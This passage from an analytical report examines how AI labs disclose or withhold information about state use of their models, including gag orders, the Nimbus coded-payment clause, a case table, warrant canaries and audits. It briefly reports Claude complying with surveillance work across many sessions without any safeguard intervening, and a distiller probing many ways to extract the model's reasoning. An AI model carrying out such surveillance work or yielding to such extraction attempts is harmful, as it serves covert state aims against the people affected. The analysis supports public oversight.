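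Defamation is a more serious risk when the lab names a business. Suppose it calls a Dubai trading firm a front for the GRU, and the firm turns out to be genuine. In an American court, the firm would generally have to prove that the accusation was false and that the lab was at least careless. In England, the lab would have to prove the accusation was true. This risk gives the lab a reason to withhold the firm's name if it is only moderately confident in the accusation, but no reason to conceal the whole incident.

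The remaining explanation for a lab's silence is commercial. An announcement may worry customers and lead lawmakers to ask how the spy got in. A lab with no duty to report can legally keep quiet for these reasons, but it shouldn't imply that the law forbids it to speak.

A listed company that has to report a breach to investors may be allowed to wait. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the Attorney General can delay the filing by telling the Securities and Exchange Commission in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, a second can add up to 30, and in extraordinary circumstances a third can add up to 60, for a total of 120. Any longer delay needs the Commission's agreement.

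AT&T used this rule in 2024, after learning in April that hackers had copied records of nearly all its mobile customers' calls and texts. It obtained two delays from the Justice Department and told the public on 12 July. The rule postpones a company's duty to disclose but doesn't forbid it to disclose earlier.

### Whether the Commerce letter was secret

The confidential government order in the June letter did not stop Anthropic from discussing it publicly. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter was secret, and Commerce sends such notices confidentially. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and published a statement that evening describing the order's scope and criticising the government's reasoning. Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

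Nothing public suggests that Anthropic broke the law by doing this. The confidentiality rule in 50 U.S.C. § 4820 (*Enforcement*) requires information about licences and investigations to be withheld from the public unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest, but it does not say that the company concerned must keep silent. Mayer Brown's analysis of the letter mentions no secrecy condition. The letter tied its threat of criminal penalties to the licence requirement, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* mentions no order to keep the letter secret.

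Chip companies had already disclosed similar orders. In 2022 Nvidia revealed a restriction on its sales to China in a securities filing and warned that it could lose up to $400 million (McGregor, *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, 2022). In April 2025 Nvidia and AMD announced new licence requirements, which the law firm Miller & Chevalier thought had come in "is-informed" letters. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*, 2025).

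The government acted as though the June order could be discussed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent it, and Fox Business reported that Lutnick later announced its withdrawal on X. "Confidential" seems to describe how Commerce delivers these letters, and it places no general duty of secrecy on recipients.

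Anthropic would have struggled to hide an order that made it switch off two models for everyone. A lab that received a letter covering only one customer could comply without outsiders noticing. If the lab weren't publicly traded, it might never have to tell anyone about the letter, though it would probably be free to. An investigator can check by asking the lab whether any law prevents it from answering questions about such a letter. If the lab clearly says "no", it can't blame the law for its silence. A refusal to answer proves little, because a lab under a gag order may refuse even that question.

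### Secrecy laws in other countries

Foreign law may also restrict what an American lab can say. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary, with a judge's approval, issue a notice requiring a company to maintain the ability to hand over data. The company may not reveal the notice's existence or contents without permission. The Act applies to telecommunications operators, a term it defines so broadly that it may well cover a company offering a chatbot in Britain.

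In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted backups. Two weeks later Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for backups from British users, without confirming any order. It told members of the US Congress that if it had received such an order, British law would forbid it to tell them. In April the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance rejected the British government's attempt to keep even the bare details of the case secret.

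The gag barred Apple from disclosing the order, but customers could see that a feature had disappeared. If a lab suddenly withdraws a privacy option in one country without explanation, an investigator should consider whether the lab has received a similar notice there.

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 covers almost any company with an online service that Australians use. Agencies can request technical help or require it by notice, and anyone who reveals a request or notice without authority can go to prison for up to five years. Companies may publish the exact number they received over a period of at least six months, which can be more informative than the numerical ranges reported by American companies.

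The secrecy duty in China's National Intelligence Law is stricter. People can complain to a higher authority if intelligence officers exceed their powers, but the law does not provide for telling the public or publishing totals. A Chinese lab's silence or denial about its own government is therefore almost worthless as evidence.

### The Nimbus contract

A government customer might also try to learn about secret demands through its contract. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel had put a clause for this purpose into Project Nimbus, its $1.2 billion cloud contract of 2021 with Google and Amazon. Israel reportedly feared that a foreign court would order the companies to hand over its data and forbid them to tell Israel.

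According to the leaked documents the journalists described, the companies would signal a disclosure by making a payment to Israel within 24 hours. The amount would depend on the telephone code of the country that had demanded the data. The payment would be 1,000 shekels for the United States, whose code is 1, and 3,900 for Italy, whose code is 39. If a gag order prevented a company from identifying even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels.

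Google said the idea that it would evade its legal obligations was "categorically wrong", and Amazon said it had no processes for getting round binding confidentiality orders. Israel's finance ministry denied that it made companies break the law. Neither Google nor Amazon answered when the Guardian asked whether it had ever used the code. The leaked documents are fairly good evidence that Israel wanted the clause, but there is no public evidence that either company made a payment under it.

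Such a payment would very likely violate an American gag order. Section 2709 forbids a company to disclose a national security letter to "any person", and a company can inform a customer as clearly with a coded bank transfer as with an email.

The clause concerns data stored in a cloud, and the reports don't connect it to a restricted AI model. But Google and Amazon also sell access to labs' models, including Anthropic's. A foreign government agency using one of those models under a cloud contract with a similar clause might learn of an FBI inquiry before the lab did. An official investigating such a customer should read the cloud provider's contract before serving a demand, and look for unexplained payments afterwards.

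## Judging what labs have disclosed and what they have kept quiet

Anthropic has described in detail how a Chinese state security bureau used Claude, but it declined to comment when Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. The labs' own reports contain a great deal about hostile governments and little about friendly ones. The labs may be protecting their own government, or they may generally disclose less about customers than about banned users.

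### Who told the public first

Each row of the table records one decision by a lab to disclose something or stay quiet, so Anthropic's September 2026 report has one row, although it covers Russian, Chinese and Iranian users. "Friendly" means the lab's own government or one on good terms with it.

| Case | State | Who told the public first | Delay after the company knew | Whom the company told | Evidence it gave |
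|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | Hostile | Anthropic | About two months | Victims and authorities, then the public | Methods, but no grounds for blaming China |
| State hackers using Gemini, late 2025 | Hostile | Google | Not public | The public | Names of groups and what they asked for |
| OpenAI's memo on DeepSeek | Hostile | OpenAI or the press; accounts differ | About a year | A House committee | Summary of an internal review |
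| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax using Claude | Hostile | Anthropic | Not public | Other labs, cloud providers, authorities and the public | Counts and types of evidence, but no records |
| Alibaba using Claude | Hostile | The press, from Anthropic's letter | At least two weeks | Senators and White House officials | Counts, with more detail in September |
| Users in Anthropic's September 2026 report | Hostile | Anthropic | Up to nine months | Authorities, other companies and the public | Often technical traces and a level of confidence |
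| UAE officials' influence campaign | Friendly | Anthropic | Not public | Other companies and the public | Contents of the user's files; high confidence |
| Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic, 2025 | Friendly | The Pentagon | None known | The public | Maximum value and general purpose |
| British services and Mythos | Friendly | The services, according to Axios | Not public | Nobody publicly | None |
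| NSA and Mythos Preview | Friendly | Axios | Not public | Nobody publicly; declined to comment | None |
| Claude in the Maduro raid | Friendly | The Wall Street Journal | Not public | Declined to confirm it | None |
| Unit 8200 and Azure | Friendly | The Guardian and its partners | Microsoft confirmed parts within two months of the report | The public | Findings from business records |
| Outsiders using Mythos Preview | None | Bloomberg | Anthropic apparently learned of it from Bloomberg | The press | A short statement |

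### OpenAI's memo and Google's reports

OpenAI sent its memo about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. Bloomberg's article in the Taipei Times (2026) says its reporters reviewed the memo, while FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, says OpenAI released it publicly. OpenAI had been raising its concerns about DeepSeek privately since shortly after the company released its R1 model in January 2025.

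In the memo, OpenAI relied on an internal review of accounts it associated with DeepSeek employees. It also described networks of unauthorised resellers and said that most distillation came from China and some from Russia. The press reports don't give the number of accounts or requests, so outsiders can't compare the campaign's size with that of the campaigns against Claude. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose article appeared in The News.

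Google published its own account the same day and did not name any distillers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) blamed researchers and private companies "all over the world". Google's shorter summary, *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026), calls the practice "a type of corporate espionage".

Google was much more specific about state hackers. It said a North Korean group had used Gemini to research jobs and salaries at defence companies, and an Iranian group had used it to invent people a particular target would want to talk to. It also listed Saudi Arabia, a US partner, alongside China, Iran and Russia as a source of propaganda made with Gemini.

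Google's February report doesn't single out China for distillation, but others have since misreported it. Mahmood told Congress that Google had accused Chinese companies of distillation, and Uren wrote that Google had done so in February. An investigator should therefore read a lab's own statement before citing it as evidence against a particular country.

### Whether labs protect their own government

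The table has six hostile and six friendly cases. A lab made the accusation in all six hostile cases, even when the press published it first. In three of the friendly cases, reporters exposed something the company had not announced: the NSA's use of Mythos Preview, the Maduro raid and Unit 8200. If three such exposures were scattered at random among the 12 cases, the chance that all three would be friendly is

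(6 × 5 × 4) / (12 × 11 × 10) ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

This is weak evidence of a real difference, and its strength depends on how one classifies the cases. Anthropic sent its Alibaba letter to officials and did not publish it. If that counts as a fourth exposure, the chance of at least three of the four being friendly rises to 27%. Nine of the 12 cases involve Anthropic, so the table shows very little about how OpenAI or Google would behave.

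Even if the difference is real, it has several innocent explanations. Labs' threat reports cover users they have banned. The NSA was a customer, and companies rarely announce what customers do with their products. A lab may also be unable to see what an agency does on a classified network, or be forbidden to discuss it. American reporters probably have better sources in the Pentagon than in China's Ministry of State Security, so leaks will mostly concern American agencies.

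The UAE case is the best evidence that labs will name states other than adversaries. Anthropic banned an account used to run a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood and against UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony for other people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic linked the work with high confidence to UAE government officials. The user had named senior officials as the intended readers in instructions to Claude. In the same report, Anthropic named S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, as the probable user of another banned account.

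The labs' behaviour therefore fits the simpler rule that they expose users who deceived them and keep quiet about customers they accepted. But the UAE case is a weak test of that rule, because the UAE does not regulate Anthropic. A fairer test would be a case in which a lab caught an American agency using a false name, and no such case is public.

### What labs gain and lose by speaking

A disclosure can help a lab get the policy it wants. In its February post, Anthropic argued that much of Chinese labs' fast progress depended on American models, so people were wrong to take it as proof that chip controls don't work. It also argued for restricting advanced chips because large-scale distillation requires them.

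A lab gains more by making its case to officials who can impose sanctions than by going to court. VentureBeat pointed out that American copyright law requires a human author, so a lab may not own its model's answers, and that contracts are hard to enforce against a foreign company hiding behind proxies.

Disclosure also warns other companies, which can look for the same users, but it doesn't seem to have deterred distillers much. Anthropic named DeepSeek and Moonshot in February but later counted far more exchanges from both: over 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and over 23 million from Moonshot between May and July.

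Its first count for Alibaba was 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June, and its second was over 151 million from May to July. So at least 122 million exchanges either took place after 5 June or were missed in the first count. Better detection may explain part of these increases, but the companies clearly didn't stop.

A lab about to sell shares has to consider how investors will react to what it discloses. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, about Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba. Ritter thought it could make Anthropic look strategically important, but that worries about the company's future profits would probably matter more. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, was less concerned, because American companies don't yet trust the Chinese copies. If Ritter is right, Anthropic had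 a financial reason to keep the campaign quiet, which makes its accusation somewhat more credible.

Publishing details can also show distillers what to avoid. One Chinese lab sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract its reasoning, and then used the methods that worked in a larger campaign. A careless report could reveal which methods work, so such a lab wouldn't need to test them. AI companies therefore have a legitimate reason to withhold some evidence from the public, though not from an auditor bound to secrecy.

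The government may be both a lab's customer and its regulator, which gives the lab another reason to keep quiet. Rolfes thought Anthropic wanted to reassure Washington of its support until the company had sold its shares. Anthropic had good reason to be careful after the Pentagon's retaliation, but it publicly attacked the Commerce Department's June order anyway, so fear of the government doesn't fully explain its silence about the NSA.

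### Whether the distillation disclosures were commercial

Critics see the distillation disclosures as lobbying against competitors. Anthropic has long supported limits on chip sales to China, and it made its February accusations while Washington was debating those limits. But a year earlier, in January 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took no position on reports of distillation and said he would "just take DeepSeek at their word" about how it trained its model.

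Some critics also called Anthropic a hypocrite. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that the company had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books and faced another complaint over material taken from Reddit.

According to the translator's summary of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce also denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries. Distillation may well be common in both, but that doesn't support the denial.

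In February, Anthropic said it was disclosing to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". In September, it wrote of a responsibility to disclose misuse and said it hoped other developers would recognise similar patterns on their own platforms.

Commercial interest probably explains some of Anthropic's choices, such as the timing and the emphasis on chips, but it doesn't explain the accusations themselves well. OpenAI separately accused DeepSeek, and Anthropic's September report includes facts that make the company look bad, such as a Chinese surveillance case in which Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened. The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but whether Anthropic pirated books is irrelevant to whether Alibaba used fake accounts.

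Selective reporting by labs is a bigger problem than fabrication. Anthropic described its September cases as examples of the most notable and novel activity it had found, and outsiders can't see what it left out. A lab could mislead readers this way even if everything it published were true.

### How to read a lab's statement

1. **Is it "no evidence of access" or "evidence of no access"?** Anthropic wrote of a Russian-speaking criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model that every attempted path had failed. That is a positive finding, though only about one hacker. After outsiders used Mythos Preview, it said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond a vendor's environment, which is weaker because it depends on how well the company looked.

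2. **Which systems, dates and behaviour does it cover?** Google wrote that it had not observed state hackers directly attacking its models, in the same report that described them using Gemini. It evidently meant attempts to copy or break into a model, so a reader who took the sentence as a denial of all use would be badly wrong. Similarly, Anthropic wrote in September that it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. That doesn't rule out a spy using a listed customer's login to translate documents.

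3. **Could the lab have seen the access?** Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a service used the model, and the lab honestly reports that it found nothing. If the lab would notice such use 80 per cent of the time, the chance falls to

   (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

If the lab would notice only 10 per cent of the time, the chance is still 18 per cent. For stolen weights running on someone else's machines, the lab's statement may barely change that estimate.

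4. **Does a gag order explain the silence?** It may explain silence about a suspected spy's account, but it is a poor explanation for silence about a US agency's own use.

5. **Has anyone outside checked?** Anthropic's findings about S2T matched a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, which had worked from a leaked company brochure. That is real support, because the two relied on different evidence. A newspaper that has only read the lab's letter adds none.

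### Ways to make silence informative

A lab's silence is evidence that nothing happened only if the lab would have disclosed an incident. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and the next one came ten months later. It was disrupting state-linked operations throughout that gap, so a reader in the spring of 2026 would have been wrong to take the lack of a new report as a sign that little was happening.

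It would help if labs committed to publishing threat reports on fixed dates and answering a set list of questions, because readers would notice a missed date or an unanswered question. Google published threat reports in November 2025 and February 2026, and Google Threat Intelligence Group published another in May 2026.

Some companies go further and publish a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have not received a certain kind of secret demand. They drop the statement once it stops being true. In its transparency report for 2014, Reddit said it had never received a national security letter. It left that sentence out of the next year's report, and readers noticed. American courts don't appear to have settled whether the government could force a company to keep publishing such a statement after it became false.

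A large lab probably can't use a canary that broad, because it may already have received such a letter. It could publish narrower statements, for example that it knows of no unauthorised copy of a named model's weights, or that no intelligence service outside a published list has access to the model. But each statement can warn readers only once. When it disappears, readers learn that something has changed but not what, and the lab may have removed it only as a legal precaution.

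Legislators can receive details that the public can't. In an August 2026 letter, a group of senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to AI models. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary" (U.S. Senate, 2026). Labs could report in the same form every six months, stating in the unclassified part how many concealed state users they had found and naming those users in the annex.

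Labs already brief Congress when they choose to. Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic told the House Foreign Affairs Committee about Chinese distillation, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A regular report would also have to cover questions labs would rather not answer, including which agencies of their own government use a restricted model.

Letters from individual members of Congress are a weak substitute. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the logs of several security incidents involving its models. OpenAI replied without providing them, and Casar (2026) called the response insufficient. Unlike a committee, a single member can't issue a subpoena. Confidentiality is also unreliable in Congress, since reporters had seen Anthropic's letter about Alibaba within two weeks of its date.

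Outside audits are the most promising option because an auditor can check what the lab could see. The auditor could open accounts under false names, send harmless-looking requests like those an intelligence service would send, and measure how many the lab catches. This would give readers a figure for the third question above. The lab would have to agree to the test without knowing which accounts were involved, and the auditor would need to publish the results even if they were poor.

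An audit of the lab can't cover a copy of the model on a classified network, so an inspector general would have to run a similar test inside the agency.
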